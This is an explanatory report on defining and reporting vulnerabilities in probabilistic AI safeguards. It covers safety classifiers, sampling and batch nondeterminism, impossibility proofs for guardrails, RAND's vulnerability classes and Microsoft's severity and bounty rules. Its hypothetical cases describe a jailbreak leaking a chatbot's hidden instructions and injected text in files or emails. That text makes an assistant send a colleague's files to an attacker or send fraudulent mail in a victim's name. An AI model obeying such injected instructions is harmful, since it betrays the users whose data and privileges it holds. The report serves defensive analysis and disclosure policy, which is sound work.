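# Defining and Reporting Vulnerabilities in Non-Deterministic Safety Controls for Language Models

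## Vulnerabilities, access controls and controls that can answer differently each time

A control is a mechanism meant to stop a system from doing something. The controls on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are mostly meant to stop them from helping people do harm. Computer security has used controls for decades, but usually of a different kind. A file permission, for example, is an operating system rule about who may open a file, and if it lets the wrong user open the file even once, it is broken and needs repair. A safety classifier, however, may be working as its developers intended even if it passes one harmful request in a hundred. It is a separate model that reads a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

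The file permission is a deterministic control, which applies a stated rule and gives the same decision whenever the same conditions hold. The classifier is a probabilistic control, whose decision comes from a learned model, so it makes errors at some rate and may decide differently on a repeated attempt. A bypass occurs when either control allows something it should have blocked. A single bypass proves a defect in a file permission but proves very little about a classifier, because the developers expected some bypasses. People in the field therefore disagree about which bypasses count as vulnerabilities, how often one must recur to be credible, how to score its severity and whom to tell.

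Most of the disagreement concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user prompts a model in a way that gets past its safeguards. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an uploaded document, and so turns the model against the user or operator it serves. In NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, the penetration tester Hussein Bahmad describes a chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its internal instructions. The team had tested it against known jailbreaks, but two days after launch a user got the instructions out with a variation that wasn't in the test suite, and nothing crashed. Bahmad doesn't name the team, so the story is more illustration than evidence, but it shows why these attacks lack the usual signs of a security failure.

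### What the standard definitions assume

The definition that matters most in practice comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each vulnerability a public number so that vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they mean the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that can be exploited to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, keeping secrets, preventing tampering with data and keeping the system running). After a semicolon, the definition adds a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

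The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *vulnerability* more broadly. Its glossary entry covers a weakness in an information system, security procedures, internal controls or an implementation, if a threat source could exploit or trigger it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists three NIST definitions, one of which includes the phrase "exploitation or misuse". "Misuse" would seem to cover a jailbreak, in which a user misuses a product whose code runs without any error.

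The assumptions behind the definitions make this harder. They are clearer in an older CVE definition, which appears on NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) page, than in the current one. The older definition places the weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" and describes the repair as typically involving coding changes. According to the same page, the programme's main purpose is to identify each vulnerability uniquely and associate it with specific versions of a code base. The definitions therefore depend on four assumptions: that there is a specification, a violation of it, an affected version and a fix.

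A file permission satisfies all four. The specification is the list of who may open the file, anybody can check whether the wrong person opened it, the bug sits in numbered releases of the operating system, and a patch removes it. A classifier has trouble with each one:

- Its specification is a policy in ordinary language plus a large set of examples. No document settles whether a borderline chemistry question falls inside. The CVE wording about an "implicit" policy helps here, but it leaves someone to decide what the policy implies.
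- A violation is hard to pin down. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that machine-learning models have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A program that runs an attacker's code has plainly changed state, while a model that gives a slightly too helpful answer has done what it always does.
- The current CVE rules require a record to identify at least one affected product, using details such as its name, version and dates, and recommend naming the fixed versions too. Most consumer models sit behind a company's interface where, as Cattell and colleagues note, users cannot see the version, and after a repair nobody outside can reproduce the problem.
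- The fix may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Retraining usually lowers a failure rate, and seldom can anyone show that it brought the rate to zero.

Cattell and colleagues respond with a wider term, "flaw", for failures that people should be able to report whether or not they are security vulnerabilities. They define it as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". This definition still depends heavily on what counts as unexpected. A developer who has measured a one per cent miss rate expects misses, so those misses may not count as flaws.

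*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, draws a different distinction, between static security vulnerabilities and dynamic safety hazards. In its account, a vulnerability exists from the moment someone codes it, even if nobody has discovered it yet, while safety hazards lie on a spectrum that shifts with what a society finds harmful. Jailbreaks fit neither description well. The weakness is in the model from release, like a coding error, but whether it matters depends on how often the jailbreak works and on a judgement of harm. The paper concedes that the line blurs for generative models and gives prompt injection as its example.

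The rest of the vulnerability reporting system depends on the same four assumptions. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software vulnerability from 0 to 10. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed time. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders for valid reports. HackerOne, which runs such programmes for many companies, counted 540% more valid prompt-injection reports in 2025 than a year earlier, according to NVISO. The figure doesn't include a starting number, and "valid" presumably means whatever each company's rules accept, so it is a better measure of how many reports these programmes now have to sort than of the level of danger.

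### How a request passes through the safeguards

Developers differ in what they deploy, but a common arrangement works like this.

1. Refusal training comes first, before any user arrives. Developers train the model on harmful requests and reward it for declining them. This adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until a refusal becomes the likely reply. It leaves behind no rule that anyone could read.
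2. When a request arrives, an input classifier reads it, often together with the earlier conversation, and produces a score, for instance between 0 and 1. If the score crosses a threshold, the system refuses and the model never receives the request.
3. Otherwise the model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The effect of refusal training shows up here.
4. An output classifier reads the reply, either while the model is writing it or at the end, and cuts it off if the score is too high.

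A harmful answer reaches the user only if every layer fails. Suppose that the input classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, the model on its own complies with 20% of harmful requests, and the output classifier misses 10% of harmful answers. If the failures were independent, 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 of harmful requests would succeed, or one in 500. They probably aren't, because a request in a form that one layer fails to recognise is more likely than average to get past the next. A skilled attacker's success rate could therefore be far higher than one in 500.

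The same request can also fare differently on different days, or twice in the same minute. The best-known reason is sampling. At each step the model assigns every candidate token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how likely the model is to choose something other than the top candidate. In a simplified case, there are only two possible openings, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer, and the refusal scores 2 points higher. At T = 1, the model refuses 88% of the time and starts to comply 12% of the time. At T = 0.5, it starts to comply about 2% of the time, and this rate approaches zero as T does. Low temperature doesn't make a model safer in general. If the helpful opening scored 2 points higher instead, lowering T from 1 toward 0 would raise the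 bypass's success rate from 88% to nearly 100%.

Context is another source of variation. Besides the user's last message, the model reads the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and perhaps the date, documents from a search, or notes from earlier sessions, so two people who type the same sentence have often submitted different inputs. The system also changes as developers retrain models, swap classifiers and move thresholds, frequently without an announcement. A researcher who tries a jailbreak on Monday and again on Friday may therefore have tested two different systems under the same name. If the Friday attempt fails, an outsider can't tell whether the developer fixed the vulnerability or the attempt failed by chance.

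### Why temperature zero is not enough

A model can answer the same prompt differently even when the temperature is 0 and the context and version are fixed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different completions, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

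All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one small divergence can lead to others.

The cause is that computers store these numbers with a limited count of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition affects the result. He gives the example of (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20, which comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. He argues that, when running language models, the variation mostly doesn't come from adding results in whatever order parallel processor cores finish, which is the explanation many engineers had given. In his test, repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave bit-for-bit identical results.

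The answer to a request can depend on which other requests the server is handling at the time. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the software splits up its long sums. A different batch size changes the order of addition and so slightly changes the rounding, which can change the token the model selects when two are nearly tied. The server as a whole is deterministic in the sense that an identical set of requests would yield identical answers, but an individual user can't control or see the other requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the team behind a widely used serving program, gives the same explanation.

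He's group then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. But the deterministic software was slower. On a smaller model, a job of 1,000 sequences took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The group had put little effort into speed, and LMSYS has since built a deterministic mode based on this work, so the gap may well narrow.

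The experiment concerned a physicist's biography and involved no safeguard, so applying its result to safety controls is an inference, though a reasonable one. A classifier is usually a neural network running on the same kind of server, so its scores should also vary slightly in the last digits. That variation would matter only for requests whose score is almost exactly at the threshold, and for the model itself only when refusing and complying are almost equally likely. Attackers who keep adjusting a prompt until it barely works would tend to produce such cases. The experiment did not measure how often this happens.

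### A control that varies, a control that errs and an exploit that misfires

Bahmad's article for NVISO notes that a fixed random seed and temperature 0 help a tester repeat a run, but the model can still violate its policy. If an operator accepts the drawbacks of removing every source of variation, a prompt that gets a wrong answer will get the same wrong answer every time. People arguing about "non-deterministic" safeguards often confuse repeatability with correctness. They also tend to include a much older problem from ordinary software.

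The first kind of control can respond differently to the same input. Suppose a tester submits one unchanged prompt 20 times, and the safeguards stop it 17 times and let it through 3 times. The natural way to describe this is by the attack's success rate per attempt, p, which the tester would estimate at 15%, with considerable uncertainty because there were so few trials. An attacker who can retry easily needs only one success, and the chance of getting at least one rises with the number of attempts.

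A control can answer each input the same way every time and still be wrong on some of them. For example, a classifier might block a harmful request in almost every wording but pass one particular wording on every attempt. For that wording p is 1, and any researcher can reproduce the failure, provided the developer hasn't changed the system. It is still a failure of a probabilistic control, because the decision comes from a learned model whose errors don't follow from rules anyone wrote.

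Ordinary software has long faced unreliable exploits of deterministic controls. The standard example is a race condition. A program checks whether a user may write to a file and opens it a moment later. If an attacker swaps the file in between, the program opens something that the check would have refused. The attack may succeed once in 10,000 tries, since it depends on what else the machine is doing at that instant. Security engineers have long treated such bugs as vulnerabilities anyway. The rule about who may write to the file is clear, each success breaks it, and programmers can reduce the success rate to zero by making the check and the opening one indivisible step.

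So "it only works sometimes" has never been a sufficient reason to dismiss a report. Unlike the wavering classifier, the race condition breaks a stated rule and can be fully repaired. Repeated trials can identify the consistent error, which occurs every time, but they can't by themselves distinguish the other two, because both occur only in some trials. That requires examining the mechanism, which usually only the vendor can do.

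Some vendors draw the boundary at access controls. *LLM Output Unpredictability* explains how the makers of Open WebUI, a program for using language models, sort the reports they receive. If crafted input leads to a bypass of an access-control, permission or isolation check, they treat it as a vulnerability and fix it. They decline a report if its whole impact is that somebody got the model to produce unwanted output or misuse a tool it already had permission to use, arguing that nothing in their code could guarantee harmless output. That argument is strong for a company like Open WebUI that builds software around models it can't patch, but weaker for a developer that trains the model and runs the classifier, and can change both.

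### Thresholds and error rates

How can a classifier that lets harmful requests through be working as intended? Its developers had to choose a threshold, and every choice lets some through or blocks people who did nothing wrong. A false negative is a harmful request that the classifier passes. A false positive is a harmless one that it blocks. Take 10,000 requests of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 harmless, with invented but plausible results at three settings:

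| Block if score is at least | Harmful requests caught | False negatives | False positives | Harmless share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 97 | 3 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 99 | 1 | 495 | 83% |

Every row uses the same classifier. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the misses from ten to one, a 1% miss rate, but raises the number of wrongly refused users from 10 to 495. At 0.2, the classifier blocks only 5% of harmless requests, yet these account for five in six blocks because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Catching the last harmful request might require refusing thousands more people. A single miss at any of these settings is consistent with the design, which is roughly why the CVE rules normally exclude bypasses of "inherently imperfect detection".

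But these rates are averages over a test set, whereas attackers search for inputs that the classifier misses and then reuse them. A classifier with a one per cent miss rate can still miss a particular wording every time, and once that wording circulates, the average no longer reflects the requests the classifier receives.

Cattell and colleagues make the same distinction using a spam filter as an example. Everybody expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email helps neither users nor the vendor. Even thousands of missed emails may require only an update to the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy procedure for getting past the filter. They also recognize that some failures are so bad that a developer cannot accept even one. They find no general rule for cases between these and the failures that show up only across billions of data points,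 and they would have someone judge each case separately.

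## NIST's proof that every fixed set of guardrails can be bypassed

Developers accept some missed requests because a stricter threshold would block too many harmless ones. A better classifier would miss fewer, but Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no classifier could catch them all. IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026. When NIST announced it in June, Vassilev said that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated the claim a day later. "Guardrails" covers nearly every safeguard discussed here, including classifiers, refusal training and monitoring.

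If Vassilev is right, a bypass can't show that a control is badly made, because the best possible control would have one too.

### How the proof works

The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a program can list the axioms. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the shortest program that can print a given string of text. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints a million random digits usually has to contain them more or less in full. Chaitin showed that every fixed proof system has some limit L such that the system can never prove that a particular string's shortest program is longer than L, even though this is true of all but finitely many strings.

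Vassilev applies this to guardrails as follows.

1. A policy marks some prompts as unacceptable. There are infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
2. He models every guardrail as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof holds.
3. He considers the statement that every program that prints x is longer than n bits, where x is an unacceptable prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
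4. He then describes a program that searches through the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts this statement for some x, and prints that x. The program must contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of code.
5. For large n, this program is far shorter than n bits. If it ever printed an x, the statement that the checker had just accepted would be false. So the checker never accepts the statement for any x, although it is often true.

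If n is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits. Even with 10,000 bits of other code, the search program would be only 10,020 bits long, about a hundredth of n. Vassilev concludes that, since every checker misses some truths, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

### A gap between the theorem and the conclusion

The five steps closely follow Chaitin's argument, but they don't establish the conclusion about bypasses. The truth that the checker misses is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without determining that length. In the body of the paper, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a truth, which is that prompt x is unacceptable under the policy. Proving that every checker misses some truths of that kind would bring him much closer to his conclusion, but the proof in the appendix uses only the statement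 about program length.

A guardrail that refuses every prompt is a counterexample to the theorem. It consists of one rule and can't verify anything about program lengths, yet no prompt can bypass it. It is useless, but the theorem doesn't exclude useless guardrails.

The search in step 4 also has a problem. As written, it runs through every unacceptable prompt up to a given length, which requires a program that can recognise them all, and such a program would itself be a perfect guardrail. A different search order could probably avoid this, but the proof would still lack a link between program length and bypasses.

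Vassilev gives a separate proof for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, the context window. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can print every unacceptable prompt, so the statement about length is false for all of these prompts. He counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker verifies the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker fails to verify, and in this case the checker has only rejected a false one.

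Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, names Vassilev's work as a key inspiration and states the assumptions more carefully. The proof system must prove only truths, a program must be able to list its proofs, and at least a fixed share of all possible interactions must comply with the policy. Hasan shows that, beyond some limit of complexity, no such system can prove that an interaction both complies and has no short description. But it may still be able to prove compliance alone, which is trivial for an interaction of any complexity if, for example, the policy permits everything. And if a verifier fails to certify safe behaviour, the error is a false alarm rather than a bypass.

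### What would make the result apply to a classifier

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) provide a better foundation for claims like Vassilev's in their preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, though they don't cite him. They call a guard exact only if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, so a guard that refuses everything doesn't qualify. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning some program can determine for every output whether the policy forbids it.

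An exact guard would be a program that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have one. A guard also can't make only finitely many mistakes, because programmers could add those as exceptions and make it exact. Every guard for an undecidable policy is therefore wrong about infinitely many outputs. Even if a guard makes some of its decisions at random, there is still an output on which it is wrong at least half the time.

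A learned classifier is a program, so the theorem covers it however well it was trained. It is harder to say whether the policy it enforces is undecidable. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but an argument from Rice's theorem, a classic result on the limits of predicting what programs do, shows that a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable. Most chatbot policies are written in ordinary language, so the question has no definite answer until someone specifies exactly which outputs they forbid. Amer and colleagues also consider messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but they assume the recipient carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They warn that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

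The theorem also assumes that outputs can be any length. Real models have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and an exact guard exists in principle, as a table with an entry for each output. Nobody could build that table, because even with only lower-case letters and spaces, there are about 10^143 texts of 100 characters. Vassilev likewise points out that no organisation could test every prompt that fits in a context window. This limit on resources is a good reason to expect bypasses, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's results.

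For deployed systems, then, the argument that some bypass always exists is mostly empirical. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents, models that act through tools, succeeded nearly every time. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has said that full robustness is probably impossible. That a bypass exists is a reasonable working assumption, at least for controls that must judge meaning. But Amer and colleagues show that exact enforcement is possible when a policy forbids specific actions, such as deleting a file, and a monitor, such as a permission check, can see and stop every action.

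### Frequency and cost

A proof that a bypass exists doesn't show how often it occurs, how much effort an attack takes or how to find it. Two classifiers could both have infinitely many bypasses even if one fails on every tenth harmful request and the other takes a skilled team a year to beat. Amer and colleagues show formally that, for any probability distribution over outputs and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. Their theorem is therefore compatible with a guard that is almost perfect in ordinary use, though it gives no general method for building one.

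Attackers choose their requests, so Amer and colleagues also put a lower bound on the expected loss from one use of a system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss that such an output causes. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of all attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, no matter how rarely the guard errs on ordinary requests.

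*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that defenders can also face severe computational barriers when filtering prompts and outputs. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain problems take too long for any computer to solve. Amer and colleagues interpret the result to mean that an efficient filter may not exist even where an exact one does. The result applies to filters that are separate from the model, as safety classifiers usually are, but it doesn't estimate the effort needed to attack any particular product.

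Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for bypassing guardrails. His practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He wants red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses first, to search constantly for new adversarial prompts. Developers would keep updating the guardrails against what the red teams find, and operators would prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal, he told NIST, is a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Developers could reach that state even though they can't eliminate every bypass.

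### RAND's 31 classes of vulnerability

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, reached similar advice by studying how AI systems are built. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) look for where and how weaknesses arise in the parts of a generative AI system, instead of starting from a list of known attacks. They cover everything from the training data and tokenization (splitting text into tokens) through the model's internal layers to the user interfaces, and identify 31 classes of vulnerability. They consider training data the greatest overall risk, because poisoned examples can plant a weakness that persists across deployments. The context window and the retrieval of outside documents are also major points of exposure, since attackers can feed text to the model through them.

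Alhajjar and colleagues describe many of these vulnerabilities as only partially patchable. Most of the 31 classes come from the content of the data, the statistical way models learn, and trade-offs in what developers train them to do, so a repair may reduce a weakness without removing it. They therefore recommend treating some vulnerabilities as structural risks and managing them with architectural safeguards, limits on use and monitoring. They note that some architectural weaknesses in traditional computing are also hard to eliminate.

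This drops one assumption behind the standard definitions, that a vulnerability has a fix. But customers can't use a class that applies to nearly every language model to tell whether one product is worse than another. Alhajjar and colleagues call for clear criteria for cataloguing AI vulnerabilities, and for security tests that account for attacks whose success varies.

### Three possible definitions

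If every useful classifier has some bypass, finding one doesn't show that a classifier is defective. A definition of "vulnerability" that covers classifiers could account for this in at least three ways.

A definition of vulnerability could count any bypass, as security engineers already do for file permissions. Reports would be easy to judge, since one confirmed success is enough. But every classifier would then be vulnerable from the day of its release, and would remain so even if its developer reduced the miss rate from one in ten to one in 100,000. Vulnerabilities would also be hard to count. Vassilev's first step suggests that adding harmless sentences to one working prompt may produce any number of others, and it is unclear whether these are one vulnerability or thousands, which is the kind of question the CVE programme largely exists to answer.

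Alternatively, developers could state a block rate or the effort an attack should require, and only a failure to meet that target would count as a vulnerability. Amer and colleagues recommend something similar: a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. This would give classifiers the specification they lack. The strongest objection is that a control can meet its target and still fail badly. Suppose a classifier blocks 9,900 of 10,000 harmful test requests, as promised, and a researcher then finds a new wording that works every time. Adding it to the test lowers the block rate only from 99% to 98.99%, yet anyone who learns the wording can get through at will. A target based on effort would reflect the discovery better, but the effort required drops sharply once the wording circulates, since the first attacker may spend months finding it and the next can just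 copy it. Developers could also set targets so low that they are sure to meet them. A stated target still seems the most promising basis for judging a control, provided that someone else checks the figure and known bypasses get separate attention.

Finally, a definition could count only bypasses with a harmful result. This would spare reviewers many trivial reports, such as those about a chatbot that can be persuaded to swear, but whether a control had failed would then depend on things outside it. A gap in a classifier would count only if the model behind it could give dangerous help, so a developer who installed a more capable model could turn a rejected report into an urgent one. A careful researcher who demonstrated the gap with a harmless request would have nothing to report. Security engineers treat a broken file permission as a flaw even when the exposed file contains nothing sensitive.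 Harm is probably more useful for deciding how urgently a developer should respond than for deciding whether the control failed.

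## Microsoft's severity rules for AI systems

Microsoft's rules for AI systems come close to defining a vulnerability by the harm it causes. A prompt injection that lets an attacker steal a stranger's email can receive the highest severity, while the same text typed into the attacker's own chat usually doesn't count as a vulnerability. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles vulnerability reports from outside the company, applies the rules to products such as Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, can read an employee's emails, files and chats.

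### From a list of threats to a severity table

Microsoft's "bug bar" is a list that matches types of flaw with levels of severity. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine-learning supplement to it. The supplement covers nine threats but assigns no severity to any of them, and it is limited to deliberate attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix. One threat includes altering a malicious input so that a classifier fails to detect it. They note that such an attack may violate no access rule and only worsen the classifier's results. They call building deepfake tools on a facial recognition service "an abuse/account takedown scenario", which suggests the remedy was to close the abuser's account rather than repair the model.

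Severity levels arrived on 8 August 2023, when Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced three categories:

- Inference manipulation means getting a manipulated response from a model without changing the model itself.
- Model manipulation means tampering with a model during training, for instance by poisoning its data.
- Inferential information disclosure means using a model's responses to work out something about its training data, its design or other people's inputs.

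Microsoft counted inserting text into a prompt as inference manipulation only if the text substantially changed the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a completely different task. For altered inputs, such as a doctored image, it required a change that "consistently leads to incorrect outputs" and has a demonstrable security impact. One wrong answer would therefore not have qualified, but Microsoft gave no figure for how often the error had to recur.

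By June 2026, Microsoft had narrowed the classification. Its definition of prompt injection now requires a specific security impact, and model manipulation is no longer listed. Microsoft dropped model manipulation from its bounty payment table in September 2025 to match the classification, according to the revision history of its *Copilot Bounty Program*. In 2023, extracting a system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions to the model) was a listed vulnerability type, but Microsoft now says it isn't a vulnerability. The leak in NVISO's story, where a chatbot revealed its internal instructions two days after launch, would not count as a vulnerability under the current rules.

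### How the current rules assign severity

For prompt injection and altered inputs, severity depends on what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. A flaw is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without that user doing anything. If the user must click something, the flaw is Important, one level lower. Microsoft separately lists a lesser impact, where the attacker can only influence the output. MSRC uses these levels as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

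The distinction between attacks that require a click and those that don't comes from ordinary software. In an older sample of its general bug bar, Microsoft lowers the severity of some attacks from Critical to Important if the victim sees a warning first, regardless of how likely people are to click through it.

When an attacker infers information from a model, severity depends on how sensitive the information is. Copying a model by querying it is Critical if the model is confidential, Important if Microsoft classes it as "general" and Low if it is public. Reconstructing training records or inferring a sensitive detail about one is Important for confidential data, Moderate for general data and Low for public data. Finding out whether a particular record was in the training data is Moderate at most. Extracting another user's input is Important if the input is confidential and Low otherwise.

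Such attacks count only if the attacker can reach a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", which is the closest the current page comes to a rule about error rates. The page gives no number, but some condition is needed because an attacker who only guesses will be right 50% of the time if half of the tested records were in the training data. Prompt injection has no equivalent condition, so an injection that works once in 50 attempts gets the same rating as one that works every time, unless MSRC adjusts the rating because the attack is hard to carry out.

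Microsoft's bounty programme requires a vulnerability to be reproducible on the latest version of the product but doesn't specify how often the attack must succeed. Microsoft also asks researchers to include the ID of the conversation in which the attack worked. This presumably lets its staff examine the original exchange even if they can't reproduce the attack.

In the 2023 rules, "not in scope" usually meant that the impact was limited to the attacker. Microsoft still encouraged researchers to report such cases as ordinary bugs through the product's feedback channel. Under the current Copilot programme, Microsoft normally pays nothing for leaked system prompts, harmful content, or injections with no security impact on other users. In a separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot that ran in early 2026, it also excluded insecurely designed agents that customers had built themselves, so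 for bounty purposes customers were responsible if they gave an agent too much power.

In December 2024, Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for a Critical case of inference manipulation in Copilot. It now offers up to $8,000 for such a case, but still offers up to $30,000 for code injection, in which an attacker gets the service to run their own code. Microsoft has also begun paying for Moderate flaws.

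For reports of harmful content, Microsoft decides only whether the report is in scope for investigation and assigns no severity. It lists eleven categories of such content, including hate speech, self-harm and information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Reviewers consider how detailed the response is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. Weapons information, for example, is in scope only if it goes beyond what is readily available to the public.

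### Who the bypass affects

Severity depends mainly on whether the manipulated output affects only the person who typed the prompt, or also another user, their data or their actions. Someone who manipulates an assistant in their own session can normally reach only data and actions that were already available to them. A partial precedent from ordinary software is cross-site scripting, an attack that runs malicious code in a visitor's browser through a trusted website. Microsoft rates it as high as Critical in its table for online services, but Low if victims have to enter the malicious code themselves.

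In a hypothetical bypass, a piece of text gets past an injection filter on 5% of attempts and makes the model follow the attacker's instructions.

In a private chat, the attacker types the text and reads the reply. Nobody else's data is involved, so the case isn't in scope as a security vulnerability even if the attacker tries 100 times and succeeds. If the reply contains harmful content, Microsoft may investigate it under the content rules.

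In a shared document assistant, the attacker puts the text in a file and a colleague asks for a summary, so the attacker and the user are now different people. If the text only makes the summary misleading, the classification is uncertain. If it makes the assistant send the colleague's other files to the attacker, the flaw is Critical if no click is needed and Important if one is.

If an agent can send mail, an attacker can also make it take harmful actions. The attacker emails the text to a victim, whose agent reads the message and sends fraudulent replies in the victim's name. This flaw would probably be rated Critical, because the agent uses the victim's privileges without anyone's approval. If the victim must approve every message, the rating drops to Important, and the victim may well notice the fraud and stop it.

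The filter performs identically in all three settings. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 such emails has a 99.4% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^100), so a 5% success rate does not make the mail agent safe. The severity comes from the access that the designers gave the model. Microsoft rates Windows flaws in a similar way. When a flaw combines with intended behaviour to produce a worse kind of attack, MSRC rates the worse attack.

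A misleading summary is harder to classify than the other examples because no data is leaked and the assistant takes no action of its own. Microsoft gives a hypothetical case in which a chief financial officer asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers. Weeks earlier, the officer had clicked a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and that click secretly influenced the assistant's advice. The company commits millions to the recommended supplier.

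This would have been fairly clearly in scope in 2023, because Microsoft assigned higher severity to manipulated responses that were shown to other users or used in decisions affecting them. The December 2024 bounty terms likewise excluded an injection only if its results affected the attacker alone or were visible to the attacker alone. The current terms require a security impact on someone other than the attacker, and Microsoft's usual examples are stolen data and unintended actions. Bad advice may no longer qualify, though it could cost a company more than many data leaks. Microsoft says it has deployed protections against this kind of manipulation and that several reported cases no longer reproduce.

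Jailbreaks expose a different problem with the test. If a user persuades a model to explain how to make a weapon, only the user sees the answer, but the potential victims are people who may never have used a Microsoft product. The security rules miss this case because they consider only harm to other users. The content rules can cover it, but they have no severity levels, so they provide no published way to rank weapon instructions above an offensive joke. Other organisations have proposed scores for jailbreaks to fill this gap.

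### Is a probabilistic filter a security feature?

For ordinary software, Microsoft doesn't require proof that anyone was harmed. Its older *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* lists "breaking or bypassing any security feature provided" as a vulnerability and rates it Important by default, though staff may adjust the rating. Examples include disabling a firewall without the user's consent and getting around BitLocker, which encrypts a computer's drive. Microsoft published the document as an illustration, so it doesn't bind MSRC, but it shows how the company's engineers think about such flaws.

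If an injection filter is a security feature in this sense, every bypass would be a vulnerability, including one in a private chat. The sample doesn't mention learned filters, but it defines a related term, "security assurance", as a security feature or other function that customers expect to protect them and that the company has told them, explicitly or implicitly, they can rely on. So whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability depends largely on what Microsoft has promised customers.

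*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, July 2025) makes only modest claims for the company's filters. It calls a defence probabilistic if it reduces the likelihood of an attack but may not stop every instance, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail. It attributes the uncertainty to randomness in the system, such as token sampling. That explanation is incomplete, because a classifier with no randomness can still miss a particular wording every time.

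The defences work in three stages. Developers first write a system prompt that makes the model less likely to follow instructions in outside material, and mark that material to distinguish it from the user's request. Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques, then checks incoming material for attacks. Both stages are probabilistic. The last stage limits the damage if an injection succeeds, and much of it is deterministic. Permissions restrict which files the assistant can read, and Microsoft blocks known data exfiltration routes. Where neither is enough, the assistant needs the user's approval before it acts.

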